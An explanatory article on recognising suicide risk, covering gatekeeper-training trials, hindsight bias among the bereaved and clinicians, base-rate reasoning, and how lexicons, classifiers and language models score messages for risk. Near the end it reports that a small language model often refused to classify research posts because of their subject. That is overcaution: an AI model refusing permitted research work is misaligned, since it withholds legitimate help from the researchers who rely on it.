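The usual remedy is gatekeeper training, which teaches ordinary people to notice suicide risk, ask about it and refer the person to help. One widely used course, Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR), can take as little as an hour. *Gatekeeper training for suicide prevention* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combined 16 randomised trials that compared people who took such a course with people who did not. The effects below are in standard deviations, which measure how much scores vary from person to person. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

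| Outcome | Straight after training | 1 to 5 months later | More than 5 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about suicide | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Confidence in one's ability to help | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Acts such as asking or referring | not pooled | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Participants in the trials came away knowing more and feeling more able to help. Their confidence mostly lasted, but their knowledge faded. The overall effect on what they did was 0.16, and the trials were too few and too varied to distinguish that from no effect.

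Even the gain in knowledge may be smaller than it looks. Small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished, and when Liu and colleagues applied a standard correction for this, the effect on knowledge straight after training fell from 0.72 to 0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.40 to 0.66. They write that this interval includes the original estimate, but 0.72 lies just outside it. The correction is unreliable when trials differ as much as these did, and another test found no clear sign of missing studies, so the true effect remains uncertain.

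Spafford, McWhirter Boisen and colleagues (2024) found somewhat more hopeful results in *The Effects of Suicide Prevention Gatekeeper Training on Behavioral Intention*, which covers 43 studies and 21,720 adults. Trainees' intention to step in rose by 1.03 standard deviations straight after the course, and their reports of doing so rose by 0.33 in the short term and 0.22 in the long term. But these figures compare trainees with themselves before the course. Some people may sign up just when they have begun to worry about somebody, and they might have asked more questions even without training. Spafford and colleagues also rate the quality of the studies as low.

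Trainees may fail to act on their intentions partly for the reasons that Owens and colleagues found, such as the fear of losing a friend, which a course can't remove. Also, a trainee who meets nobody in danger for six months has no chance to use the training, so a good trial of behaviour needs trainees who see a great many people.

Chen, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Teacher Gatekeeper Skills for Suicide*, tested whether training helps schoolteachers identify and respond to students at risk of suicide. They randomly assigned 84 schools in Yunfu, a relatively poor city in southern China, to receive an eight-session course at once or to wait for it. The course included role-play in which teachers took turns as the helper, the student at risk and an observer. Over the next 12 months, 2,051 class teachers in the trained schools identified 2,096 students as being at risk, while a similar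 number of untrained teachers identified 1,335. The trained teachers reported talking to 37% of the students they had identified and referring 20% to professional help, compared with 22% and 12% for the untrained teachers.

This is the most encouraging result for behaviour, but it rests on teachers' reports about themselves after a course meant to make them do these things. Chen and colleagues did not check how many of the extra students were at risk or record what happened to them. Even after eight sessions, teachers reported talking to only 37% of the students they believed to be in danger, though a colleague may have talked to some of the others. This looks much like the gap between noticing signs and talking about them that emerged in the British and Irish interviews.

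Suicidal adults most often tell partners and friends, who are also hard to recruit for training. *A mixed-methods evaluation of a large-scale online gatekeeper training* (von Spreckelsen, Waslam and colleagues, 2026) followed adults who took a free one-hour online course in the Netherlands about suicide in young people. Of the 9,182 who joined the study, only 288 had enrolled as a young person's friend and 659 as a relative. Nearly all the rest took the course for work or study. About 40% of the friends, relatives and others with a personal interest had dropped out by the end of the course, compared with about 15% of those taking it for work or study.

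Among participants who answered again after three months, knowledge and confidence were still higher than before the course, but the study had no untrained group for comparison. Those who had since taken further training were more likely to have talked to a young person with suicidal thoughts, but they may have been keener to begin with or more likely to meet such young people through their work. Participants said that talking about suicide had become easier, but that some young people resisted help and there were too few services to send them to.

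### Whether training prevents attempts

Liu and colleagues did not include suicide attempts or deaths among the outcomes they pooled. Isaac and colleagues (2009), in *Gatekeeper training as a preventative intervention for suicide*, reviewed large studies of military personnel and physicians that reported fewer suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths. But these were not randomised trials, and the reviewers could not tell how much of the improvement was due to the training. More recently, von Spreckelsen and colleagues described the evidence for young people as mixed, with some studies finding less suicidal behaviour among those around the trainees and others finding no difference.

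Part of the difficulty is that a trial would have to be very large. Suppose that 2.9% of adolescents attempt suicide in a year, as in the US survey, and that a course could prevent one attempt in five. A trial would need about 12,000 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction, and more if it assigned whole schools rather than individuals. It would need far more students to detect a reduction in deaths. The lack of proof that gatekeeper training saves lives is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't.

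Training young people may work better than training the adults around them. *Cultural Adaptation of the teen Mental Health First Aid tMHFA Program* (2023) cites a review by Mann and colleagues in which programmes that taught high-school students directly succeeded more often at preventing suicide attempts. It links this to the finding that many adolescents turn to a peer first.

One such course is teen Mental Health First Aid, three 75-minute classes on how to help a friend with a mental health problem. A central message is to bring in a trusted adult, which directly addresses the problem of secrecy. Mental Health First Aid (2023), the organisation behind the US version, reports that students' intentions improved in a study of 1,915 students at 44 American high schools. For instance, more said they would tell an adult if they were worried about a peer.

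Hart, Morgan and colleagues (2022), in *teen Mental Health First Aid*, ran a stronger test in four Australian schools, where one year group took the mental health course and another took physical first aid, in random order. Some of the researchers worked for the organisation that teaches the mental health course. About 1,600 students read a description of John, an invented boy their own age with depression and suicidal thoughts, and chose from a list what they would do if he were their friend. A year later, the share who chose at least one unhelpful response had fallen from 68% to 54% among students who took the mental health course, and from 68% to 66% in the comparison group. Students who took the mental health course also chose more of the helpful responses and felt more confident.

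The students' behaviour towards real friends changed less, if at all. Of the students who had met someone their age with a mental health problem in the past year, 88% in each group said they had offered help. Among those who had helped, 35% of the trained students and 49% of the others reported doing something unhelpful, but once the researchers had allowed for differences at the start, the gap could easily have been due to chance. Hart and colleagues also asked students who had been struggling themselves what their friends had done for them, and found no improvement. This is arguably the fairest test, because it doesn't rely on helpers to judge their own help.

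Only a little over half of the students completed the survey a year later, and few of them could answer the questions about real friends, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The share who offered help also had little room to rise, since about four in five students who knew a struggling peer were offering it before any training. Teenagers in this trial were mostly willing to help but needed to learn what to say and whom to tell. Nobody has yet shown that three classes change what teenagers say or whom they tell when a real friend is struggling.

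### Whether asking can do harm

Several of the bereaved informants kept quiet because they feared making things worse. In the Australian survey, one of the unhelpful responses was to avoid talking about suicide because it "might put the idea in their head". Researchers have good evidence on whether asking about suicide does harm, because they ask about it routinely and have to show ethics committees that doing so is safe.

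*Longitudinal studies support the safety and ethics of virtual reality suicide* summarises two meta-analyses. One found that assessing people's suicidal thoughts in research had no significant effect on those thoughts or on distress. The other found that exposure to suicide-related content slightly reduced suicidal thoughts and the likelihood of suicidal behaviour. *Understanding suicidal transitions in Australian adults*, the plan for a long-term study that asks about suicide repeatedly, reviews similar work and reports that such questions very rarely cause distress. Suicidal participants were much more likely to say that being asked had been a relief. Even frequent, detailed questioning of people at high risk did not increase their distress.

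The studies of asking people about suicide used volunteers who knew what the study was about, and the researchers had a plan for anyone in danger. A friend asking at home has no such plan. Still, if the question planted or strengthened the idea of suicide, that effect should have appeared in studies that repeatedly asked people at high risk. The studies don't show how an angry or dismissive reply to the answer affects the person. Anyone who asks should be ready to hear a yes, stay calm, and contact a crisis line together with the person if neither of them knows what to do next.

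*Early interventions for self-harm among children and young people* warns that teaching whole classes about mental health may lead some pupils to mistake passing distress for illness, and that the most vulnerable may fare worst. It cites a trial of mindfulness lessons with 8,376 pupils in 84 British schools, which found no benefit on the main measures and slightly worse results on five others among pupils who had the lessons. The trial did not test suicide prevention training, but its results are a reason to check school programmes for harm as well as benefit. They concern lessons for whole classes, and are no reason to hold back from asking a friend who seems to be in trouble.

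## Why the signs look clear afterwards

Nearly all the relatives and friends whom Owens and colleagues interviewed could name warning signs, but they named them after the death, when they knew the outcome. At that point, it is easy to confuse the proportion of people who died by suicide who had shown a particular sign with the proportion of people showing that sign who will die by suicide. The two proportions can be very different, as they were for the kitchen smoke alarm, and suicide is far rarer than fire in a badly wired kitchen.

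People looking back after a death are answering the first question, while a friend who is worried tonight has to answer the second. Looking back also changes how the sign itself appears, and psychologists have measured the size of that change.

### Judging with the ending in hand

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable once one knows its outcome. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students in Israel 150-word accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, such as a British campaign in Nepal in 1814 or a patient's course of therapy. Each account came with four possible endings. Some students read only the account, while others were also told that one of the endings was the true one. Different groups were told different endings, so most of these were false. All the students then estimated from the account how likely each ending had been.

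In all 24 comparisons, students who had read an ending thought it more likely than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one set, students gave the British a 34% chance of winning if they had read no ending, and 57% if they believed that the British had won.

The ending also changed which details seemed to matter. One sentence in the account said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students rated its relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale if they thought the British had won, 4.1 if they thought the British had lost, and 4.3 if they had read no ending. Similarly, the gift of a record collection may seem slightly odd at the time, then come to seem the most important event of the spring if the giver dies a month later.

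Fischhoff told a second group of students to answer as if they had not read the ending, but this didn't help much, and their estimates still leaned towards it by 9.2 points. A third group guessed what other students, who had read no ending, would have said, and were off by 8.7 points. People therefore overestimate both what they would have known and what others knew. A relative who asks another how they could have failed to see a suicide coming may be making the same mistake.

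Fischhoff prefers the explanation that people fit the outcome into everything else they know about the event, so naturally that they don't notice. People may also reason backwards from the ending, as someone solving a maze from the exit never sees the wrong turnings.

Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failures. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found that people remembered their expectations as closer to what happened than they had been, but rated the outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before. Hindsight bias is common but not universal, and a bereaved person may equally feel that the death came without warning.

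As Fischhoff acknowledges, an outcome can teach people something about what came before it, so some of the change in view is justified. After a suicide, it is reasonable to think that a remark about being a burden was more serious than it had sounded. But it is a mistake to think anyone could have known this from the remark at the time.

### Clinicians and the same case

Psychiatrists are prone to hindsight bias too. In a randomised experiment, 235 American psychiatrists read about a fictional 34-year-old man who had come to an emergency room with suicidal thoughts and gone home with an appointment for the following week. Half of them also learned that he had died by suicide two days later. All received the same notes and a reminder to use only those notes, but those who knew about the death rated his risk when he left as higher. They were not detectably more likely to say that his psychiatrist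 had given poor care. The difference in risk ratings was clear among general psychiatrists, but not among members of a professional body for forensic psychiatry, who rated the risk higher than general psychiatrists did even without knowing the outcome. Only about a quarter of the invited psychiatrists took part.

In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied groups of doctors in England and Wales as they discussed a patient's risk. Halfway through, the doctors learned that the patient had died by suicide, had killed someone, or had neither come to harm nor harmed anyone. They still favoured the same treatment, but they explained the case in a way that led to the outcome they had heard. Those who heard about a killing began to point to passages about danger to others that they had paid less attention to before. Those who heard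 that nothing bad had happened thought much better of the original plan. These are preliminary results from ten participants, so they illustrate how hindsight bias works but can't show how often it occurs.

Hindsight bias may be worse when there is more material to review. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* found hindsight bias among physicians in acute care, and suggests that reviewers with a fuller record have more material to search for confirmation of a bad outcome. A friend who rereads three years of messages after a death also has a large record to search.

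Skilled clinicians read the records of 78 psychiatric patients, half of whom had died by suicide, without knowing which half. Their judgments of who had died were about as accurate as chance. When researchers added records of the patients' aftercare, blind ratings missed 60% of the suicides.

In *Perception of Suicide Risk in Mental Health Professionals*, Gale, Hawley and colleagues (2016) showed that professionals can be confident about whether a patient died by suicide even when his history gives no indication either way. They wrote a short description of a young man with a long-term mental illness, with no mention of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or past attempts. They told 400 doctors, nurses and social workers that it came from a set of 20 cases, ten of which had ended in suicide. There was no right answer, and nothing in the text favoured either outcome, but 58% said that he had died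 by suicide. Of the 400, 105 were at least 80% sure that he had, and 78 were at least 80% sure that he had not.

In *Clinical Prediction of Suicide and Undetermined Death*, Brådvik, Berglund and colleagues (2017) interviewed nurses and nursing assistants at an addiction centre in Malmö, Sweden, within days of each former patient's death, when the staff knew that the patient had died but not how. The staff remembered 157 of the patients. They thought suicide was the cause for nine of the 20 who had died that way. Some of the other 11 histories would probably have looked different to them once they knew the cause.

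In 12 more cases the staff remembered talk of suicide that they had dismissed as "only a threat" or "just when drunk". None of these 12 deaths was recorded as a suicide, but in eight the investigation could not establish what the person had intended. The father who blamed "the drink talking" made a judgement that experienced staff also make. The Swedish figures are a reason to take such talk seriously even when the person has been drinking.

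### Starting from the deaths

Much of what researchers know about warning signs comes from psychological autopsies. According to *The case for case–control studies in the field of suicide prevention* (Pirkis, Nicholas and Gunnell, 2019), early ones described only people who had died by suicide. Such studies can estimate a sign's sensitivity but not its specificity or positive predictive value, because both require data on people who did not die by suicide.

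The study of Korean police records is one of these, and others are still being published, often for good reasons. *Suicidal Communication Prior to Suicide in Children and Young Adults* covers everyone in those age groups who died by suicide in Sweden in one year, which is an unusually complete set, but it lists the lack of a control group as a limitation.

*The communication of suicidal intentions* (2016) estimated that nearly half of the people who die by suicide have communicated their intention. Across the studies that included controls (similar people who did not die by suicide), the odds of suicide were 4.66 times as high for those who had communicated their intention (confidence interval 3.00 to 7.25). Such communication is therefore much more common before suicides than otherwise, but the paper found it too inaccurate overall to tell who would die.

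Some researchers use people who died in accidents as controls, so that all the informants are bereaved. But people who die in accidents also tend to have had harder lives than average, which hides real differences, and some deaths recorded as accidents are suicides. Pirkis and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians examined 240 deaths that English coroners had attributed to accident or misadventure, and judged 131 to be probable suicides.

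Living controls avoid both problems but introduce others. In one British study that Pirkis and colleagues describe, only 64 of 286 potential controls agreed to take part and name a friend or relative for an interview, and people who agree to join such studies tend to be better off and better educated. The informants also differ, because a bereaved mother has gone over her son's last months many times looking for an explanation, while the mother of a living man has had no reason to.

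*The validity of proxy-based data on loneliness in suicide research* shows how researchers try to account for this. For each person aged 60 or over who had died by suicide in a set of rural Chinese counties, a computer picked a living neighbour of similar age and the same gender, and interviewers spoke to two people who knew each of them. The neighbours also answered for themselves, and Pirkis and colleagues note that these answers about loneliness agreed only fairly well with those of their informants. So family and friends have an imperfect view of how lonely someone is, even when there has been no death to distort their memory.

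### From a sign to a risk

Bayes' rule connects the two questions. Let D stand for death by suicide within some period and S for a sign. The probability of D among people who show S is

P(D given S) = P(S given D) × P(D) ÷ P(S)

and the probability that someone who shows S will not die by suicide is

P(not D given S) = P(S given not D) × P(not D) ÷ P(S)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(S) and leaves the rule in its odds form:

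odds of D after the sign = odds of D before the sign × P(S given D) ÷ P(S given not D)

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The last part of the formula, P(S given D) ÷ P(S given not D), is the likelihood ratio. It measures how many times as common the sign is among people who die by suicide as among people who don't, and it equals sensitivity divided by one minus specificity. Someone looking back after a suicide sees only P(S given D), and doesn't see how common the sign is among people who live or how rare suicide is.

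*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh et al., 2019) gives figures for the sign most people would think of first, a person saying they are thinking about suicide. It combined 71 studies in which researchers or clinicians had recorded whether people expressed suicidal ideation and later learned who had died. The studies covered about 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide.

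| | All studies | Psychiatric patients | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of people who died by suicide, share who had expressed suicidal ideation (sensitivity) | 41% | 46% | 22% |
| Of people who did not, share who had expressed none (specificity) | 86% | 81% | 96% |
| Of people who had expressed it, share who died by suicide (positive predictive value) | 1.7% | 3.9% | 0.3% |

The answers to the two questions are in the first and last rows, which show 41% and 1.7% across all studies. The last row is based only on the 29 studies that followed a whole group forward in time, for an average of 9.1 years.

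For people outside psychiatric care, for example, the likelihood ratio is 22% divided by 4%, or 5.5. Suppose 14 in every 100,000 people die by suicide in a year, close to the US rate. At such low risks the odds and the probability are almost the same, so we can multiply the risk directly by 5.5. The risk for someone who expresses suicidal ideation is then about 77 in 100,000, or 1 in 1,300.

Counting people gives the same result. Of 100,000 people, 14 die by suicide, and about three of those 14 had expressed suicidal ideation. About 4,000 of the people who don't die had also expressed it. The other 11 deaths occur among the roughly 96,000 people who had not, so their risk is about 11 in 100,000, only slightly lower than the 14 in 100,000 for the whole group.

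The calculation is only an illustration. McHugh's sensitivity and specificity come from studies that followed people for very different lengths of time, while the 14 in 100,000 refers to a single year. Sensitivity also ranged from 0% to 97% across the individual studies, perhaps partly because some counted milder suicidal thoughts than others did.

The studies in the meta-analysis also measured suicidal thoughts at the start, often years before a death. Such thoughts can come and go within hours, so McHugh and colleagues think many people who had expressed none probably developed them closer to their death. It would be surprising if a disclosure last night weren't a much stronger sign than one five years ago, but the question hasn't been settled. Only four of the studies examined suicide plans, which had a clearly stronger link with later death than suicidal thoughts in general.

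### Why there is nearly always something to find

Most signs people remember after a death are vaguer than a statement about suicide. For example, the friend had slept badly, cancelled a dinner or snapped at someone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten such signs, each occurring in 20% of people in any given month, and that they are unrelated to each other or to suicide. The chance that a person shows none of them in a month is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. So about 89% of people show at least one sign in a month, and 32% show three or more.

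Anyone who searched the last month of a person's life for these signs would therefore nearly always find one, even though the signs carry no information. That rate is close to the 92.9% of Korean suicides in which police records held at least one sign. Some of the Korean signs surely reflected suicidal distress, but we can't tell which from the percentage.

Real signs tend to occur together. Someone who is depressed may sleep badly, cancel dinners and be irritable in the same week, so fewer people would show at least one sign than in the example, and more would show many. People looking back after a death also have no list of ten signs written in advance. They can see a sign in withdrawal, but also in the calm that one widow remembered in her husband.

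Combining several people's observations helps, but less than it seems to in hindsight. Suppose three friends have each noticed a different sign, and each sign is twice as common among people who will die by suicide within a year. If the signs are independent, together they multiply the odds by eight, which raises the risk from 14 to about 112 in 100,000, or roughly 1 in 900. If all three friends noticed the same withdrawal in different ways, the risk is lower. Either way, the signs are a good reason for one of the friends to ask, but they don't make suicide nearly as certain as it seems after a death.

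### Why a disclosure still needs an answer

A friend's disclosure of suicidal thoughts needs a prompt response, even when the figure is 1 in 1,300. That figure covers only death within a year, and other outcomes matter too. The 4,000 people in the example who had expressed suicidal ideation and did not die count as false positives only because the calculation is about deaths. They had told someone that they were thinking of ending their lives, and a friend would have had good reason to respond to any of them.

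Some people who showed a warning sign may be alive because somebody responded, such as a sister who drove over and stayed the night. A study that counts only deaths groups them with people who were never in danger, so each person saved this way lowers the sign's positive predictive value.

Even a faint worry justifies asking a friend about suicide. Calling the police to a friend's home or having someone detained in hospital needs stronger grounds, because it can do real harm if the worry is mistaken, and screening whole populations raises the same problem on a much larger scale. McHugh and colleagues found that suicidal ideation is a poor predictor of suicide, but they still conclude that asking about it will always be a central skill for mental health professionals, because patients who express it are communicating how distressed they are. Friends, too, can ask, listen and help the person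 reach a crisis line or a doctor without having to predict anything.

### Guilt after a suicide

According to *Feelings of Blameworthiness and Their Associations With the Grieving Process*, guilt is so common after a suicide that researchers have mostly taken it for granted and seldom asked why some people feel more of it than others. All eight families in *Surviving families* described guilt, and its intensity changed over time. Much of this guilt is about missed signs. In *Ethnic Minority Groups’ Experiences of Suicide Bereavement*, several people felt that they had failed someone by not noticing the person's distress. The relatives in *Experiences of Bereaved Families by Suicide in South Korea* had noticed changes but had not known that they pointed to suicide. One relative's wife had spent her last month lying at home without appetite. She had said that she wanted a break and would feel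 better after it, which could also have meant that she was tired.

*Surviving families* also describes a man who went to his brother's house repeatedly one night to ask for money. The last time, his brother refused, and the man died less than half an hour later. The brother still feels guilty. If the man had lived, the refusal would have been an ordinary, reasonable answer, and probably neither of them would have remembered it.

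Hindsight bias would make people think "I should have known" whether or not anyone could have known, so the strength of the feeling is not evidence that it is true. In some cases a question or a phone call might still have helped, and nobody can find out afterwards which cases those were. But whether something might have helped is a separate question from whether anyone was at fault. The psychiatrists who knew about the death made this distinction, at least on paper, when they rated the patient's risk as higher without judging his doctor more harshly.

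Some of the bereaved knew about the suicidal thoughts because the person had told them. They may have believed the person would come through it, as most people who disclose such thoughts do. It would still have been good advice to ask more questions or involve someone else. Those who didn't were often afraid or had promised not to tell, and it doesn't mean they cared any less.

Fischhoff also worried that hindsight stops people learning, because when the past doesn't surprise them they think there is nothing to learn from it. A family who come to believe the signs were plain may start to watch a surviving son for the same ones, and feel reassured when they don't appear. He may show different signs or none, so it is safer to ask him directly how he is and whether he has thought about suicide.

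## How a program turns messages into a risk score

A family that watches a surviving son for the signs they remember is working from one past case, while a program that scores messages usually works from hundreds or thousands. Someone had to decide for each of those cases whether the writer was at risk. Five texts from an invented student called Nora can show where such decisions enter. Nora is fine but has an essay due, and over two days she sends these texts to friends: "Missed the bus again", "This essay is killing me", "Sorry, can't make Friday", "Tell Jonas the soup was amazing" and "So tired, going to bed".

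### From a phone to a set of entries

The program first needs the messages, which may come from a platform's servers, an app on Nora's phone or, in most research, a download of public posts. Each message becomes a row with its content, time, sender and the message it replies to. For *SuiChat-CN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) stored 258,228 messages this way, from 20 public Chinese-language Telegram groups about suicide.

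The researchers replaced account IDs using a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same meaningless string. Nora's five messages would stay linked without showing who sent them. Hashing her account ID doesn't remove names inside the messages, such as "Jonas", so someone has to find and remove those separately. Anyone with a list of account IDs could also hash them all and look for matches, unless the researchers had mixed in a secret value.

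Wang and colleagues also removed emojis, links and any message shorter than three characters. This makes the text easier to process, but a two-character message can be a complete answer in Chinese, and a laughing emoji may be the only evidence that a remark was a joke.

The program then divides the messages into entries. An entry can be one message, a day of messages or a stretch of conversation. In the Telegram study, the program started from a message that contained a suspicious word and added the messages before and after it as long as the gaps were under five minutes. It also added earlier messages that people were replying to, and it stopped at about 30 messages or an hour. The researchers chose these limits by trying 100 combinations on 50 labelled examples. A rule like this would not put Nora's texts in the same entry, because they were spread over two days.

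### Counting words

The simplest way to score an entry is with a lexicon, a list of words and phrases that a program searches for in text. *Text Psychometrics* describes two lexicons. LIWC-22, a general-purpose tool, counts words in 117 categories, such as family, anger and first-person pronouns. The Suicide Risk Lexicon covers 49 risk factors, including hopelessness and discrimination. GPT-4 Turbo drafted its first word lists, and clinicians then checked them.

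The counts, divided by the length of the text, are features, the numbers from which a program calculates its score. A common method for combining them is logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, adds everything up and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1. With invented weights, it might look like this:

total = −4 + 0.4 × (% of words about death) + 0.2 × (% of words about tiredness)

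score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

Nora's five texts contain 24 words. One of them ("killing") is about death and one ("tired") is about tiredness, so each feature is 4.2%. The total is −1.5 and the score is 0.18. If the threshold for an alert is 0.5, the program doesn't send one.

But suppose the program scores each message separately. One of the five words in "This essay is killing me" counts as a death word, which is 20%. The total is now 4 and the score is 0.98, well above the threshold, even though only the division into entries changed, not what Nora wrote. A real system would reduce this problem by learning its weights from text divided in the same way as Nora's, but its scores for very short messages would still vary widely.

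During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the scores fit a set of labels as closely as possible. A label is the answer that a model is trained or tested against. A score of 0.98 therefore means that texts with similar features were nearly always labeled "at risk" in the training data, not that Nora has a 98% chance of attempting suicide.

False alarms like this one are the best-known failure of lexicons. *In their own words*, a set of case studies of adolescents' phone language, used a lexicon tailored to young people's slang but notes that it can't tell active intent from jokes or exaggeration. General lists of positive and negative words do worse. *Using General-purpose Sentiment Lexicons for Suicide Risk Assessment in Electronic Health Records* found that the lists it tested had no rating for words such as "alcohol" and "plan". It also notes that "low" is negative when it describes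 mood but positive when it describes risk.

Lexicons also miss indirect language. Wang and colleagues built a list of 3,508 expressions. A language model proposed indirect ones, and two psychology experts removed mistakes. In an analysis based on a smaller set of expressions, 37.6% of the high-risk chat segments contained only indirect expressions. The dataset includes only conversations that contained something on the list, so it leaves out the hardest cases, and nobody knows how many suicidal people in those groups never used any of the 3,508 expressions.

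### Learning from labelled texts

A trained classifier can learn from labelled examples which words matter, rather than relying on a fixed list. *RSD-15K* (Zheng, Tao and Zhou, 2025) used 14,613 posts by 1,265 users of r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. Raters had sorted the posts into four levels: Indicator (no sign that the writer is at risk), Ideation, Behavior (preparation or self-harm) and Attempt. One of its classifiers was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Its inputs were word counts, sentence statistics and the times of the posts. Timing mattered most, especially changes in the gaps between posts and the share of posts written at night.

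XGBoost still gave the right level for only 42.5% of users. Almost 49% of the posts in the dataset were at the Ideation level, so a program that always answered "Ideation" might have done better. (The test used the level of each user's latest post, and that mix may differ.)

Methods that count words ignore word order. "I don't want to die, I want a break" and "I want to die, I don't want a break" contain the same words. These methods can also score well overall while missing a small group entirely. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) compared many methods on 516 r/SuicideWatch posts that a psychiatrist had sorted into four levels with the same names. A logistic regression on word counts classified 57% of the posts correctly, more than nearly every other method, but never assigned a post to "Ideation", the smallest group.

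Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all risk levels, so ignoring a level with few examples lowers it considerably. The word-count program scored only 0.40, while random guessing would have scored 0.24.

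Transformer models, such as BERT and its relatives, represent each word in the light of the words around it, so the two sentences about wanting a break look different to them. They learn general patterns from large amounts of text, and researchers then fine-tune them, which means training them further on labelled examples. On the posts that Zheng and colleagues collected, a transformer called DeBERTa reached 76% accuracy. (Their macro F1 scores for four of the five programs don't match the averages of the scores for the separate levels, so their finer comparisons are unreliable.)

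*Beyond Risk Prediction* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer DeBERTa system that was entered in a challenge with 1,635 posts from r/SuicideWatch. Its weighted F1, an average that gives larger groups more weight, was 0.81. However, it correctly labelled only about 73 of the 114 posts in the Attempt group, which had the fewest examples to learn from. Transformers of this kind also have a limited input length, and *Reading Between the Signs* (Blum, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of the user histories on a Dutch youth forum were too long for BERT-type models.

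### Prompting a large language model

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that can classify or interpret new text. The largest models need no labelled examples, because a written instruction, called a prompt, can describe the risk levels. Krishnan and colleagues gave several models a prompt written by the psychiatrist who had rated the posts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest macro F1 (0.56), ahead of Claude Fable 5 (0.52) and GPT-5.5 (0.51). With so few posts, models with such close scores could easily rank differently in another sample.

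Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the psychiatrist's level exactly for 59% of the posts and was within one level for 89%. Asking it to reason before answering lowered its macro F1 to 0.44. But reasoning helped on a second set of short statements written by a clinician, so prompting advice based on long posts may not apply to texts like Nora's.

OpenAI's moderation tool, which platforms use to flag harmful content, scored 0.40. It separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones well, but it often overestimated the risk, placing 69 of the 123 Behavior posts in the Attempt group. The researchers had to convert its output scores into four levels using cut-offs they set by hand, and better cut-offs might have improved the result.

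The wording of a prompt can act as a threshold for how readily a model flags a post. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) tested three prompts that asked GPT-5 to separate posts in r/SuicideWatch from posts in r/teenagers. A prompt that told the model to look for subtle signs caught nearly every r/SuicideWatch post, but its F1 was only 0.71. These figures imply that it also flagged about four in five of the r/teenagers posts. A sceptical prompt caught 90% of the r/SuicideWatch posts and raised F1 to 0.88.

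Blum and colleagues asked LLaMA-3-8B, a small model from 2024, whether Dutch posts were suicidal. It often refused to answer because of the subject, and even with the best prompt, it found only 34% of the suicidal posts. After fine-tuning, it found 91%. Small models can gain a lot from fine-tuning, though it isn't always worth the effort.

### Comparing Nora with herself

So far the program has compared Nora's words with other people's. It can also compare her later messages with her own usual pattern, which is called a within-person baseline.

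Suppose a program marks each of Nora's messages as negative or not. Over the last eight weeks the negative share was 9, 12, 10, 7, 11, 10, 13 and 8%. The mean is 10% and the standard deviation is 2 percentage points. This week it is 16%. The distance from her own mean, in standard deviations, is

(16 − 10) ÷ 2 = 3

which is far outside her usual range. Now add her friend Sam, who complains about everything, and suppose that the average among all users is 20%, with a standard deviation of 8 points between people.

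| | Usual share (standard deviation) | This week | Compared with own past | Compared with other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nora** | 10% (2) | 16% | +3.0 | −0.5 |
| **Sam** | 30% (6) | 33% | +0.5 | +1.6 |

A program that compares people with each other would pick out Sam, who is behaving as usual, and rank Nora as more cheerful than average. A program that compares each person with their own baseline would pick out Nora. Her behavior has changed, but only because of an essay, so it would be wrong to infer that she is in danger.

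The method also needs plenty of messages. If Nora sent only 50 a week, a steady rate of 10% would vary by about 4 points from week to week by chance, and a week at 16% would not be unusual. Even with enough messages, a threshold of two standard deviations would flag an ordinary person roughly once a year if the weekly shares followed a bell curve. On the Dutch forum, half of the users had made three or fewer posts and replies for the program to analyze, so most users had no usable baseline.

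If someone has been suicidal for months, their baseline already includes the danger. A weekly average can also hide a crisis that lasts two hours, as many did in the study by Coppersmith and colleagues. Withdrawal is one of the better-supported warning signs, but if Nora stopped writing altogether, her share of negative messages would be undefined. A program has to track the number of messages separately to detect silence.

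### Where the labels come from

Every trained model depends on its labels, which seldom record what happened to the writer. *Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data*, a review of 136 studies, found that labels most often came from the platform or community where the text appeared, and that few studies checked them against clinical information. The table shows how much label sources differ.

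| Study | Text | Source of the label | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Posts in two Reddit forums | Which forum the post was in | F1 0.98 |
| Hu and colleagues | r/SuicideWatch posts | Trained annotators | Weighted F1 0.81, four levels |
| Zheng and colleagues | r/SuicideWatch posts | Trained raters | Accuracy 76%, four levels |
| Krishnan and colleagues | r/SuicideWatch posts | One psychiatrist | Macro F1 0.56, four levels |
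| Wang and colleagues | Telegram group chats | Psychology graduate students and language models | Macro F1 0.77 with a prompt and examples, up to 0.88 after fine-tuning, six categories |
| Blum and colleagues | Earlier posts on a youth forum | A model's reading of later posts | Balanced accuracy 0.73 |

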